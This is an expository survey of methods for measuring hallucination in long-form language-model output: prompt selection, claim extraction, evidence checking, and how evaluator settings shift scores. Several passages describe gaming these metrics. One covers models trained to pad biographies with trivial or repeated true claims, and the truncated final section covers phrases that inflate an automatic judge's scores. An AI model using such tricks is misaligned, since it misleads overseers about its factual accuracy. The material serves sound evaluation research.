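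The prompts in *FACTORY* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) narrow the choice of facts further. One asks what challenges Benni McCarthy faced in his first seasons as head coach of Cape Town City FC and how the team did in league and cup competitions. This nearly specifies which facts the response should supply. The researchers also told models to include as many specific details as possible, such as names, numbers and dates, which discourages generalities but leaves the choice of details to the model.

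To find out why their prompts were hard, Chen and colleagues took 100 of the hardest and replaced each with about two general prompts on the proper nouns in it. Without retrieved documents, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had higher precision on the general prompts than on the detailed ones, but the general prompts were still fairly difficult. The researchers conclude that the original prompts require both rare knowledge and reasoning across several facts. The difference could also come from the model's freedom to choose facts. A model asked generally about a football coach can write about the clubs and seasons it recalls most reliably, while the detailed prompt removes that option. The experiment changes both the required reasoning and the freedom to choose, so it can't separate their effects.

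Prompts can also discourage vague answers by demanding sources. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations, and half from papers with more than 1,000. Every prompt instructs the model to cite sources for its factual claims. After the first answer, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions.

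Outside programming, the evaluators draw five claims from each response and count a claim as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In programming, they flag the whole response if it contains an invented package, import or function call. In the original results, GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning had an average hallucination rate of 53.8% without web search and 38.2% with it. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were 60.0% and 30.2%. The test was still hard for newer models in mid-2026, when the rates without web search were about 60% for Claude Fable 5 and 47% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

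A true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination here, so these rates are not comparable with the unsupported share in a biography test. When GPT-5.2 answered research questions with reasoning but no web search, 28.1% of its claims cited a source that failed the existence check, and 73.8% had content that failed the support check. So most failures were claims that went beyond the contents of a real paper. The evaluators extract only claims that come with a reference, so they would not have checked the same statements if the model had cited nothing.

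Drawing the same number of claims from each response gives long and short responses similar weight. Fan and colleagues argue that it also keeps models from benefiting when they write fewer, less informative claims. But if a model writes only safe claims, the evaluator can draw only safe claims, and drawing them at random doesn't change the response's expected precision.

The follow-up questions also give the evaluator less control over the topic. The simulated user bases each question on the conversation so far, so two models that start from the same question can receive different ones later. A model that mentions an obscure case in its first answer may have to discuss that case in its second. In the three domains with citations, hallucination rates rose over the turns, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later. The rate fell in programming, where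 the researchers noticed that conversations often moved from a broad request to a small fix, which left less room for invention.

If the subject of a prompt does not exist, no claim about it can be right, whichever facts the model chooses. Bang and colleagues built prompts about invented animals, medicines, shops and events, partly by recombining real names, and counted how often a model treated the thing as real. The rate, averaged over the two kinds of invented name, was 7% for Llama-3.1-405B, 42% for GPT-4o and 86% for Mistral-7B.

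This measures whether a model abstains when it should, but it may be a poor substitute for a test of rare facts. In a separate experiment with short questions, Fan and colleagues compared invented artworks and research papers with real but little-known ones. Models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the real ones. The researchers suggest that a little-known work leaves some trace in the training data, enough for a model to guess but too little for it to guess correctly.

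### Choosing prompts because models fail on them

Many evaluators look for hard prompts because models have become too good at the easy ones. LongFact, a widely used set from 2024, has 2,280 prompts that a language model wrote on 38 topics. OpenAI charted the hallucination rates of seven of its models without web access. The rates were as low as about 1% on LongFact, and between about 4% and 38% on the biography prompts. A test can hardly rank models when several of them have a rate of 1%, so some evaluators now keep the prompts that models do badly on.

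Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, began with real requests, the opening messages of conversations in a public collection of one million chats. After cleaning, they had 294,333 distinct prompts. Software grouped these by topic and set aside 48.5% that belonged to no group, which the researchers excluded as too specific. Language models then picked out prompts whose answers a web search could verify, and rated them for clarity and for interest to a broad audience, among other things. This left about 4,200 prompts with answers from the models in the original chats. The final set consists of the 1,000 whose answers had the highest hallucination score, after a manual check for unsuitable prompts:

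H = (U + 0.5 × D) / √V

where V is the number of verifiable claims in the answer, U the number that the evidence does not support and D the number that the evidence cannot settle.

Dividing the number of unsupported claims by the square root of the total keeps the errors in long answers from being obscured, but it also favors prompts that call for long answers. An answer with 4 unsupported claims out of 16 scores 4/4 = 1, and one with 16 out of 64 scores 16/8 = 2, though a quarter of the claims are unsupported in both. The set therefore contains prompts that elicited many errors, which are not always the prompts with the highest error rates. The prompts are real requests, but most of the unusual ones are missing because the filters removed niche topics before the ranking.

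The 1,000 prompts fall into three tiers by which models answered them in the chats. The 532 hard prompts come from conversations with the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, and the 332 moderate and 136 easy prompts come from conversations with weaker models. When Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tested GPT-4o with their own checking method, its precision was 76% on the hard prompts, 81% on the moderate ones and 92% on the easy ones. The design produces this pattern, because a prompt that a weak model answered badly may not be difficult for a strong one.

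*FACTORY* applied a fixed cutoff instead. Language models wrote questions from Wikipedia titles and passages retrieved for them, and Chen and colleagues kept those on which Llama models had less than 60% precision. Human annotators then edited or rejected unsuitable prompts, leaving 10,156. The researchers chose a hard subset of 421 from these, on which Claude and GPT models had about 50% precision. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025 with retrieved documents, and had people judge a sample of the claims. Typical precision was about 90% on LongFact, 85% on FactBench's hard tier, 75% on the full *FACTORY* set and 60% on its hard subset. Response length was similar across the sets.

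The researchers chose the subset for a precision of about 50%, so the models used to select it were guaranteed a low score. A stricter cutoff would have lowered their scores further. Their 60% score therefore does not mean that they get 40% of their claims wrong in ordinary use.

Selecting hard prompts can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each make errors in 5% of their claims on nine prompts out of ten and in 40% on the remaining one, for an overall error rate of 8.5%. Suppose also that the two models' hard prompts are unrelated. If an evaluator keeps only the prompts that were hard for the first model, that model's error rate will be 40%, while the second's will still be 8.5%. The effect is normally smaller because real models share many weaknesses. But the six models in the *FACTORY* test included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had helped to select the hard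 subset, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had not. Ranking the three on that subset would put GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at a disadvantage.

Chance also makes the selected prompts look harder than they are. If 4,200 prompts were all equally hard, with 30 claims per answer and a 10% chance of error for each claim, some answers would still contain five or six errors. An evaluator who kept the 1,000 worst, as in FactBench, would find an error rate of about 17% in those answers, but new answers from the same model to the same prompts would have a rate of about 10%. Reporting only results from new answers, as both teams did, avoids this bias, but some prompts will still have been selected by chance and not because they are hard.

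Mistakes by the checker have a similar effect, and generating new answers doesn't remove it. If a judge model tends to reject true claims about a topic, prompts on that topic will look hard and be more likely to stay in the set. FactBench also counts each claim that the evidence can't settle as half an error, which favors prompts that ask for opinions. One of its hard prompts asks for the strongest countries in the video game Civilization 5. Chen and colleagues found words such as "best" or "top" in 16% of the hard prompts and suspect that part of the difficulty comes from subjectivity. They had annotators remove subjective requests from their own set, along with hypothetical questions and questions whose answers change over time.

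Adversarial sets are still useful for finding weaknesses and checking whether later models overcome them. They are less useful for explaining why models fail, because a prompt can be selected because its topic is rare, it requires reasoning, it is ambiguous or it confuses the judge. RiDiC's tiers are based on page views, counted without looking at any model's answers, so the selection did not guarantee that GPT-5 would have lower precision on the River Yare's tier than on the Yangtze's.

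## Splitting a response into claims

The evaluator has to split the model's response into a list of claims. The number of claims is the denominator of factual precision, so how the evaluator splits the text can change the score even if every later check is correct.

Extraction usually has four steps. Software divides the response into sentences, and a language model called the extractor breaks each sentence into claims. The extractor or a second model then replaces pronouns and other vague references, so that "She taught there until 1970" becomes a claim that names the woman and the school. Finally, the evaluator discards what can't be checked, such as advice, opinions and fiction. Some methods combine steps or skip one.

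In an invented example, a model writes, "The botanist Elena Marsh was born in Leeds in 1912 and discovered two orchid species in Peru in 1948." One evaluator might extract three claims, covering her profession, her birth and her discovery. Another might extract six: she was a botanist, she was born in Leeds, she was born in 1912, she discovered two orchid species, she did so in Peru, and she did so in 1948. The sentence's precision therefore depends on how the evaluator splits it as well as on its errors.

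| Details that are wrong | Precision with six claims | Precision with three claims |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the discovery | 5/6, or 83% | 2/3, or 67% |
| Number of species, place and year of the discovery | 3/6, or 50% | 2/3, or 67% |
| Birthplace and year of the discovery | 4/6, or 67% | 1/3, or 33% |

If one model makes the errors in the second row and another makes those in the third, the two evaluators will disagree about which model is more accurate. Both splits are defensible, since using six claims lets a reader see exactly which detail is wrong, and using three stops the evaluator from giving credit for "she did so in Peru" when the discovery itself is made up.

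*MedSNIP* (2026), a benchmark for checking medical claims, uses both kinds of split. In health information for consumers, its rules divide "X can cause drowsiness, dizziness, and confusion" into three claims, one per side effect. In descriptions of clinical cases, each sentence is normally a single claim, and a chain of causes stays together.

### FActScore's procedure and assumptions

FActScore, the method from the 2023 biography study, aims for the smallest claims. Min and colleagues gave InstructGPT one sentence at a time and asked it to break the sentence into independent facts. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) reports that the software adds worked examples that resemble the sentence and limits the extractor's output to 128 tokens. In the human study, annotators then corrected the list, splitting 18% of the machine's claims and merging 34%, so they found the claims too small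 more often than too large. The automated version leaves out this correction.

One sentence in the study said that the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared in "various TV shows" and named three. This sentence was split into eight claims. Wikipedia supported four: that she had appeared in various TV shows, that she had appeared in *ASAP*, that *ASAP* is a TV show, and what the letters stand for. It did not support the two claims that she had appeared in the other shows. The annotators marked the last two claims, that those programs are TV shows, as irrelevant because they depended on the unsupported appearances. Half of the eight claims were supported, but an evaluator who extracted only the three appearances would find only one of three supported.

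Irrelevant claims count against the model in these scores. For PerplexityAI, 64.9% of the labels were "supported", 11.1% "not supported" and 14.8% "irrelevant", and the rest were abstentions. Its published score of 71.5% is the share of claims labelled "supported" when abstentions are excluded. Excluding irrelevant claims as well would raise that score to about 85%, and ChatGPT's from 58% to about 65%.

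FActScore depends on three assumptions:

- Whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate.
- Every claim has equal weight.
- The source does not contradict or repeat itself.

Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they meet these conditions reasonably well, but the data contain exceptions. Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer has "inventor" in its title, yet other text in Wikipedia credits Alexander Graham Bell with inventing the metal detector decades before Fischer patented one. It is therefore debatable whether Wikipedia supports the claim "Gerhard Fischer is an inventor". In the article on the Australian politician Tim Fischer, the text gave 2009 as the year he became ambassador to the Holy See, while a table gave 2008. The researchers warn against using the method where facts are nuanced or disputed, or where sources often conflict.

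### Leaving out what cannot be checked

Biographies consist almost entirely of checkable statements, but an answer to a history question may also contain analogies, advice and hypothetical cases. FActScore extracts claims from these too. It also leaves pronouns in place, as in "His notable film credits include The Game." This does little harm when the checker is given the person's Wikipedia page, but a web search for that sentence would not include the person's name.

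SAFE, a 2024 method that checks claims with Google Search, adds steps meant to solve both problems. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that SAFE extracts claims using FActScore's prompt with a short task description in front. SAFE then uses one prompt to rewrite vague references and another to remove claims that aren't relevant to the question. Processing 100 claims one after another with GPT-4 took 35 minutes.

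Song and colleagues object to the relevance filter mainly because it removes claims it should keep. They ran SAFE's extraction on five texts with 211 claims. The filter removed about 23 of the claims (11%), and 58% of those were relevant. One user had asked how castles looked when they were fully furnished and whether any were especially beautiful. The response named Castello Maniace in Sicily, and the filter removed the claim that the castle was built between 1232 and 1239. The other items it removed were empty statements, such as "Castello Maniace is Castello Maniace", or not claims at all, and a better extractor would not have produced them.

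About 13 wrongly removed claims are weak evidence, but Amatya, Setty and colleagues later found a similar problem with a different relevance filter in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026). In a manual check, their filter was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

VeriScore, which Song and colleagues proposed instead, extracts only verifiable claims, defined as those that "describe a single event or state" with all the modifiers needed to identify what is meant. This definition favors larger units than FActScore's, closer to the three-claim version of the Marsh sentence. The extractor is given one marked sentence, up to three sentences before it and one after, and the user's question if there is one. It can use this context to fill in names, places and dates as it writes each claim, so VeriScore needs no separate revision step. VeriScore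 also has no relevance filter.

VeriScore's extractor seems to distinguish factual writing from fiction. It found 2.08 verifiable claims per sentence in biographies, 0.92 in a varied collection of chat responses and 0.03 in short stories. Song and colleagues also asked three people to compare claim lists from VeriScore and SAFE for 120 texts. The raters preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgments, and 19 of those preferences were hesitant. They complained that SAFE had extracted claims such as "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number."

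This result supports VeriScore's extraction, but the comparison favored it in two ways. The raters had to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce. The researchers also ran SAFE without its relevance filter to save money, and that filter might have removed some of the claims the raters disliked.

VeriScore's extraction method is still in use. *VeriFastScore* (2025) builds a faster method on it, and *Beyond Precision* (2026) adopts it directly. However, VeriScore's output varies between runs, which a single published score doesn't show. When Amatya and colleagues ran it twice on the same responses, the claim lists were identical for fewer than half of them. Two annotators also independently reviewed 300 of its extracted claims and agreed that 24 were not claims.

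### How much the extractor affects the score

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, tested claim extraction separately from the other steps. They took biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 models, split them into claims with several methods, and computed FActScore for each method. The average score for the same biographies changed with the method.

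They also counted how many of the extracted claims the original sentence actually made. The average per biography ranged from 20.0 to 42.3 across methods, and their own method scored highest. It follows an idea of the philosopher Bertrand Russell, with each claim meant to state a property of one thing or a relation between two.

A bad extractor can also leave out claims or add new ones. One example is the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." If the extractor omits the nationality, the model isn't penalized for that error. If it adds that Babbage was a dancer, the model is penalized for something it didn't write. An extractor might also correct an error while rewriting a sentence, which is presumably why *MedSNIP* instructs its extractor not to correct claims that look wrong.

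Wanner and colleagues prefer the method that yields the most claims faithful to the sentence. A weakness of this criterion is that overlapping claims also raise the count. For example, SAFE extracted four claims from a statement about Longwood House, Napoleon's residence on Saint Helena: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. The statement implies all four, so all would count in SAFE's favor. But the raters in the VeriScore study objected to such lists because they give one statement a disproportionate effect on the score.

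Lage and Ostermann replaced FActScore's commercial models with models that anyone can download. They scored how similar each extractor's claims were in meaning to the human-corrected lists, with a maximum score of 1. Gemma averaged 0.867, Olmo 0.864, Llama 3.1 0.813 and Qwen 0.619. Qwen apparently did badly because it wrote out its reasoning along with the claims. They matched each extracted claim to the most similar human-corrected one, so the scores may not reflect claims that an extractor missed.

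They then scored ten older models with Olmo as the extractor and Gemma as the judge. All ten scored lower than under either original automated version of FActScore. GPT-4, for instance, got 50.1%, compared with 73.1% and 59.9%. The judge changed along with the extractor, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from extraction. The correlation with the original scores was above 0.99, but a high correlation is fairly easy to get when the models' new scores range from 9% to 50%. The two original versions disagreed about whether GPT-4 or ChatGPT was more accurate.

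*ElementCheck*, the 2026 method, avoids most splitting by using the sentence as its unit. It discards sentences with nothing to check, then lists the pairs of things that each remaining sentence explicitly connects, such as a person and a discovery. If these pairs link up into a single network, with no two things more than three links apart, a judge model checks the sentence whole. Otherwise it checks each pair separately, with the full sentence as context. It rewrites any pair it can't settle as a new, short claim and searches for evidence again. A sentence passes only if all its parts do, so one wrong year would make the whole Marsh sentence unsupported.

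On one set of responses, SAFE checked an average of 94 claims per response and VeriScore 34, while *ElementCheck* checked 17.5 sentences. An error that affects only one unit would therefore lower precision by about 1, 3 or 6 percentage points, depending on the method. The larger units did not make the verdicts much less accurate. On 2,468 sentences that both methods covered, *ElementCheck* and VeriScore were about equally good at separating supported from unsupported sentences, with balanced accuracies of 73.8% and 74.4%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each of the two groups.)

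The rule for deciding which sentences to split seems to matter little. When each rule split the same share of sentences, the network rule had a balanced accuracy of 66.1%, and the alternatives, including choosing sentences at random, had between 64.5% and 65.7%.

### Trivial and repeated claims

A model can exploit extraction by writing statements that are almost certain to be true. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, give the example of a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and gets a perfect score. The trick also works as padding. Suppose a biography contains ten claims, six of them supported, for a precision of 60%. If the model adds ten trivial true claims, 16 out of 20 are supported and precision rises to 80%, although the text has the same four errors and no new information. In general, k trivial claims change a precision of s/n to

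(s + k) / (n + k)

It would take 70 of them to raise the same biography to 95%.

To test how well this works, Jiang and colleagues trained two small models, Mistral-7B and the much older GPT-2, to write biographies full of statements like "Adil Rami has certain abilities." They trained other versions to repeat one easy fact in different words. Mistral-7B's ordinary biographies had a FActScore of 54.0%. Its trivial biographies scored 83.0%, and GPT-2's scored 82.2%, so a model with very little knowledge beat the ordinary biographies of a better one by 28 points. These models were deliberately trained to inflate their scores, but training that rewards supported claims can also favor true statements that are off topic.

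Their remedy, Core, sits between extraction and checking and works with any extractor. It selects claims as follows:

1. A language model trained to recognize implication checks whether each claim follows from the sentence it came from. Claims that do must make up at least a set share of the final selection.
2. The same kind of model compares every pair of claims. If one implies the other, Core can keep at most one of them.
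3. Core gives each claim a weight for informativeness. The evaluator first lists statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "X is a person", "X breathes" and "X is famous". Another model estimates how probable the claim is, given each of these statements. The weight is the negative logarithm of the highest estimate. A claim with a probability of 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.05 gets 3.0. If a statement on the list already implies the claim, the weight falls slightly below zero.
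4. An optimization program picks the set of compatible claims with the largest total weight. The evaluator checks only these and computes precision as usual.

Ten copies of "Biden is a human" all imply one another, so Core could keep at most one. It drops that one too, because "Biden is a person" implies it. If the original ten claims are distinct and informative, the biography's precision returns to 60%.

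Core can also reverse some of the splitting. If an extractor returns both a compound claim and its parts, Core keeps the compound when it is less probable than the product of the parts' probabilities. This means a model can't get credit by listing every possible answer. In one example, a response claims that a coin lands both heads and tails. One of the two parts is right, so checking them separately gives a precision of 50%. Core keeps the compound claim instead, which is false, so the precision is zero.

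| Biographies, scored with FActScore | Without Core | With Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, trained to be trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, trained to repeat | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to be trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, trained to repeat | 35.4% | 5.4% |

With Core, the ordinary biographies score highest. A finer extractor alone did not achieve this. With the Russell-inspired method, ordinary biographies scored 53.9%, almost the same as before, and trivial ones still scored 75.9%. In another test, the researchers falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies and then added trivial sentences. Under plain FActScore, fewer than ten such sentences were enough for the falsified versions to outscore the originals, which never happened with Core.

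Core also changes the scores of honest text. On medical questions, the score for ordinary Mistral-7B responses fell from 83.4% to 71.3% when the researchers added Core to SAFE. They tested whether Core resists manipulation but did not compare its scores with human judgments, so it is unclear which figure is closer to the truth.

Jiang and colleagues caution that Core may not stop every kind of manipulation and that it depends on the accuracy of the models that judge implication and probability. The weights also affect only which claims Core keeps, and all kept claims count equally. "The river supports local farming" does not follow from "X is a river", so Core would keep it and count it as much as the river's exact length. Core also cannot detect facts the model left out, so the model's choice of facts still affects the score.

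### Equal weights

Because all claims have equal weight, a wrong birthplace lowers the score as much as a wrong cause of death. A reader who wants to know how someone died would consider the wrong cause of death much worse, while a local historian might care more about the birthplace. With equal weights, the evaluator doesn't have to decide whose priorities to use.

They are not neutral, however, because the number of claims about each subject depends on the extractor. The orchid discovery supplies half of the claims in the six-claim version of the Marsh sentence, but a third in the three-claim version. Events with many dates, places and numbers therefore tend to affect the score more, whether or not they are more important.

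A long response can get the main answer wrong and still have high precision if its other claims are correct. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a response that is asked how many planets the solar system has and says "nine" but gets everything else right. They collected responses to 6,733 prompts and had a language model remove or falsify the most important piece of information in each. FActScore hardly changed when the information was missing and fell by only about 5–7% when it was wrong.

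Their solution is to have a model label each claim as vital, okay or less important, and then compute precision over the vital claims alone. They also flag any response with an unsupported vital claim. Responses to questions with a single answer averaged 22.4 claims, of which 4.3 were vital, so one wrong vital claim lowers precision by about 23 points instead of 4 or 5. For open-ended prompts, 11.3 of 29.0 claims were vital, so the same error lowers precision by about 9 points instead of 3. The smaller gain makes sense, since a request for a biography has no single answer. The test is somewhat circular because language models chose both which information to falsify and which claims were vital.

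*MAD-Fact* (2025) collects several strong models' answers to the same prompt and gives a claim more weight the more of those answers contain it. This gives a plausible ranking of importance without human labels, but the weights depend on the average probability that the reference models mention a claim. A rare fact that most of them omit gets little weight or none, so the method reinforces sampled evaluation's existing bias toward common facts.

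## Checking claims against evidence at scale

Once the evaluator has a list of claims, software checks each one against the knowledge source. It turns the claim into a search query, retrieves passages, uses a judge model to decide whether they support the claim, and records a label. A mistake at any of these steps can make a true claim count as a hallucination or a false one count as supported.

### From query to label

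An evaluator who knows the subject of a text in advance can send the checker to the subject's Wikipedia page. General-purpose checkers such as VeriScore search Google for each claim instead, and these searches often run into different things that share a name. English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers, and Braslavski and colleagues counted 3,293 non-unique names among the rivers with a page. Shared names are more common among obscure items, so a search about a rare topic is more likely to return pages about something else.

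The checker then ranks the passages and gives the judge only the best few, since long inputs are expensive and distracting. For example, *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), which checks the output of AI research agents, cuts documents into chunks of 15 sentences and keeps the five that best match the claim. If the ranking leaves out the sentence that would confirm a true claim, even a perfect judge will reject the claim.

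Giving the judge more text doesn't necessarily solve this. *ElementCheck* tested different amounts of evidence with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The checker caught only 16% of the unsupported sentences with ten search snippets per sentence, 11% with twenty, and 9% with passages from full web pages. The method also runs a second search on short claims rewritten from the doubtful parts. Combining this search with ten snippets raised the share caught to 52%, but lowered the share of supported sentences accepted from 95% to 89%.

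The judge's task is usually a yes-or-no question. The FActScore software gives the judge the passages and the claim, followed by "True or False?", and compares the likelihoods of the two answers. The passages make a large difference. With ChatGPT as the judge, Min and colleagues estimated InstructGPT's precision at 82% without passages and 48% with them.

Even when given passages, a judge model may rely partly on what it learned in training. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) examines automatic scores for summaries, where the judge also has to decide whether a text supports a statement. Given Wikipedia-style documents containing false information, GPT-4o-mini scored a true summary that contradicted the document higher than one that matched it in 3.1% of cases. With accurate documents, it scored the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2% of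 cases. In open-ended evaluation, relying on prior knowledge could help the judge accept a true claim when the search fails, but it could also lead the judge to accept a misconception it shares with the model under test.

Judges also approve items that aren't claims. VeriScore extracted bare song titles, such as "One Moment More", from a list in a biography of the singer Mindy Smith and labelled them supported.

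Finally, the checker labels the claim. The evidence may support the claim, contradict it or do neither, but most checkers record only "supported" or "not supported". Distinguishing all three cases is difficult. On the 2,468 sentences that both covered, *ElementCheck* had a balanced accuracy of 57% with three labels and VeriScore had 52%, compared with 33% for guessing.

### One storm, three sets of evidence

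The label also depends on which documents the checker can search. Braslavski and colleagues checked responses about rivers, disasters and cars against each item's own Wikipedia page, then again with the top ten Wikipedia search results added. For items in the tail, they also tried adding the pages that link to the item's page.

Tropical Storm Edouard's own page supported only one of the four claims in GPT-5's sentence about the storm. With search results, the judge also accepted the claims about heavy rainfall and localized flooding, which raised precision from 25% to 75%. It accepted the remaining claim, that Edouard never reached hurricane strength, only when given the linked pages.

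GPT-5's claim about another storm, that Hurricane Debby dissipated without causing severe destruction, failed with all three sets of evidence. Such claims may be hard to confirm because writers seldom record what a storm did not do.

The table shows how many percentage points precision changed when the researchers added search results to the item's own page.

| Class | Model | English, head | English, tail | Chinese, head | Chinese, tail |
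|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | Llama | −3 | +4 | −5 | −6 |
| Rivers | Qwen | −4 | +4 | −5 | −8 |
| Rivers | GPT-5 | −8 | +3 | −13 | −20 |
| Disasters | Llama | −2 | +5 | −1 | −15 |
| Disasters | Qwen | −7 | +4 | +3 | −17 |
| Disasters | GPT-5 | −12 | −1 | +1 | −24 |
| Cars | Llama | −1 | +3 | −4 | −3 |
| Cars | Qwen | −4 | +1 | −5 | −7 |
| Cars | GPT-5 | −10 | −4 | −7 | −13 |

In English, the extra evidence lowered every score in the head and raised the two small models' scores in the tail. GPT-5 gained only on obscure rivers. In Chinese, 25 of the 27 scores across the head, torso and tail fell, and the other two rose slightly, both on the 20 disasters in the head.

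Every drop in the table must come from measurement error. Under the judge's prompt, a claim counts as supported if at least one paragraph supports it, so with perfect retrieval and judging, adding documents could never lower a score.

One likely cause is that the judge is given only five paragraphs, so a paragraph about a different flood can displace the relevant one. The researchers suspect that their software ranked Chinese passages especially badly. The scores based on a single page may also have been too high, because the judges were small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and may have accepted unsupported claims more readily when all five paragraphs were about the right storm.

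The choice of evidence also changes comparisons between models. On tail disasters in English, GPT-5 led Llama by 20 points when the evidence was the item's own page, but by only 10 with linked pages.

### When a true claim has no evidence

A fact's absence from a source is evidence against a claim only if the source would probably have included the fact if it were true. If a film star's page lists all of her films, she probably didn't appear in one that is missing from the list. If a short page about a minor river doesn't mention a tributary, that is much weaker evidence that the tributary doesn't exist.

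Min and colleagues re-examined 30 unsupported PerplexityAI claims and found that 13 were each contradicted by a single sentence in Wikipedia. For another 7, the annotators could reject the claim only after reading the whole page, often because the page didn't mention something it should have if the claim were true. One such claim was that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but her page and the film's page don't mention each other. Another was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to charities, which could easily be true without appearing on his page. The other 10 cases included subjective statements and annotation errors.

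This is a small sample from one system, and everyone in the study had a Wikipedia page. The problem is probably worse for subjects with short pages. Let a be the share of a model's claims that are true, and c the chance that the source documents a true claim. If the judge makes no mistakes,

measured precision = a × c

Suppose 80% of a model's claims are true for both a famous river and an obscure one. If the source supports 95% of the true claims about the famous river and 60% of those about the obscure one, measured precision is 76% for the famous river and 48% for the obscure one. Of every 100 claims about the obscure river, 52 count as unsupported, and 32 of those are true.

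Both a and c probably fall as a subject gets more obscure, because both depend on how much people have written about it. A falling score therefore doesn't show how much of the decline comes from the model and how much from the source. The linked pages in the RiDiC study don't separate the two effects, because they also come from Wikipedia.

Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against Wikipedia and the open web. For Llama-3.1-8B, average precision was 35% with web search and 14% with the subject's Wikipedia article. The web results supported nearly every claim that the article supported, but the article supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web results did. Some of the gap may come from retrieval, because the Wikipedia check searched passages of 25 words, which can separate a fact from its context. Even so, many claims that count as hallucinations when checked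 against Wikipedia have support elsewhere.

The web is only a partial solution, because it brings back the problem of shared names and any source can be wrong. When Braslavski and colleagues compared river lengths in September 2025, Wikipedia listed the Chicago River as 156 miles long and Wikidata listed it as 1.6 miles.

Someone testing a model on rare topics could report contradicted and undocumented claims separately. If the source and the judge were reliable, the model's error rate would be at least the contradicted share and at most the two shares combined. These limits would be rough at the current accuracy of judges that label claims as supported, contradicted or undocumented.

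### A separate checker for each task

Missing evidence is less of a problem when the source is nearly complete. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) uses such sources for some of its nine tasks, each of which has its own way of dividing and checking responses.

| Task | What the software checks | How it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Write Python code | Each imported package | Looks it up in the Python Package Index, a public registry |
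| Find references for a claim, usually a false one | The title of each reference | Looks it up in Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers |
| Summarize or simplify a text (two tasks) | Each claim | GPT-3.5 compares it with the original text |
| Write a biography | Each claim | FActScore |
| Describe a meeting between people who could not have met | The whole response | Llama-2-70B decides whether the response accepts that they met |
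| List or count things that meet a condition (two tasks) | Each listed item | A program compares it with a full list |
| Answer yes or no and give reasons | The yes-or-no answer | A program compares it with the known answer |

If a package is missing from the registry, the model probably invented it, but a river's tributary that is missing from Wikipedia may still be real. The historical task doesn't need documentation because it uses events that couldn't have happened. For example, one of its prompts is about a meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born.

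These checks are reliable partly because they are narrow. A package can exist and still be wrong for the job, and a real paper may not support the claim the model attaches to it. Ravichander and colleagues leave checking for that second kind of error to future work. The judge models also made some errors, agreeing with manual labels 83% to 92% of the time on three of the tasks that used them.

GPT-4's hallucination rate ranged from 4% to 86% across the tasks, but these rates are hard to compare because the unit being checked may be a package in one task and a sentence-length claim in another. The method also can't cover most open-ended writing, because there is no registry of everything that could be true of a person or a river.

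### How much the settings change the score

Amatya and colleagues measured how much the score depends on the evaluator's choices. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and versions of it trained with five published methods for reducing hallucination, changing one part of the evaluation at a time.

| Change to the evaluation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Leave out claims that are irrelevant to the prompt | Precision falls by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on general questions |
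| Use the Wikipedia article instead of web search | Precision falls by about 20 points on biographies |
| Raise the recall target from 5 claims to 29 | The original model's combined score falls from 0.44 to 0.33 on the same biographies |
| Replace GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b as the judge | Up to a third of the labels change on short answers to TruthfulQA questions |

The first two effects are for models that still wrote long responses. The drop from removing irrelevant claims is an upper limit, because the filter often removed relevant ones by mistake.

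The recall target is the number of supported claims a response needs for full recall credit, and the combined score averages precision and this measure of recall. Researchers often set the target at the median number of claims in the responses they are comparing, so adding one model can change the scores of all the others. When Amatya and colleagues recalculated the target with one retrained model included, it rose from 20 claims to 23 on biographies, and the only significant improvement by a method that still produced long answers disappeared.

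They conclude that the evidence source, the recall target and the judge each changed the results more than any training method did. This is true of improvements, since no method raised the combined score by more than about 0.02, but not of losses. One method cut accuracy on TruthfulQA from 42% to 17%, while changing the judge raised the original model's accuracy only from 42% to 47%.

The experiment also doesn't show how a new judge would affect scores for long responses, but *ElementCheck* provides some evidence. It ran VeriScore with five models, each doing both the extraction and the judging. The share of sentences that received a verdict ranged from 56% to 88%, and balanced accuracy on those sentences ranged from 58% to 65%. Two evaluators who both report a "VeriScore" may therefore be using versions that differ considerably in coverage and accuracy.

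### Misleading the checker

A model can also raise its score by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs that were especially common in summaries with high automatic scores and used them to build the phrase "the document discusses", which has no factual content and isn't a full sentence. They also tried a sentence asserting that the summary agreed with the document.

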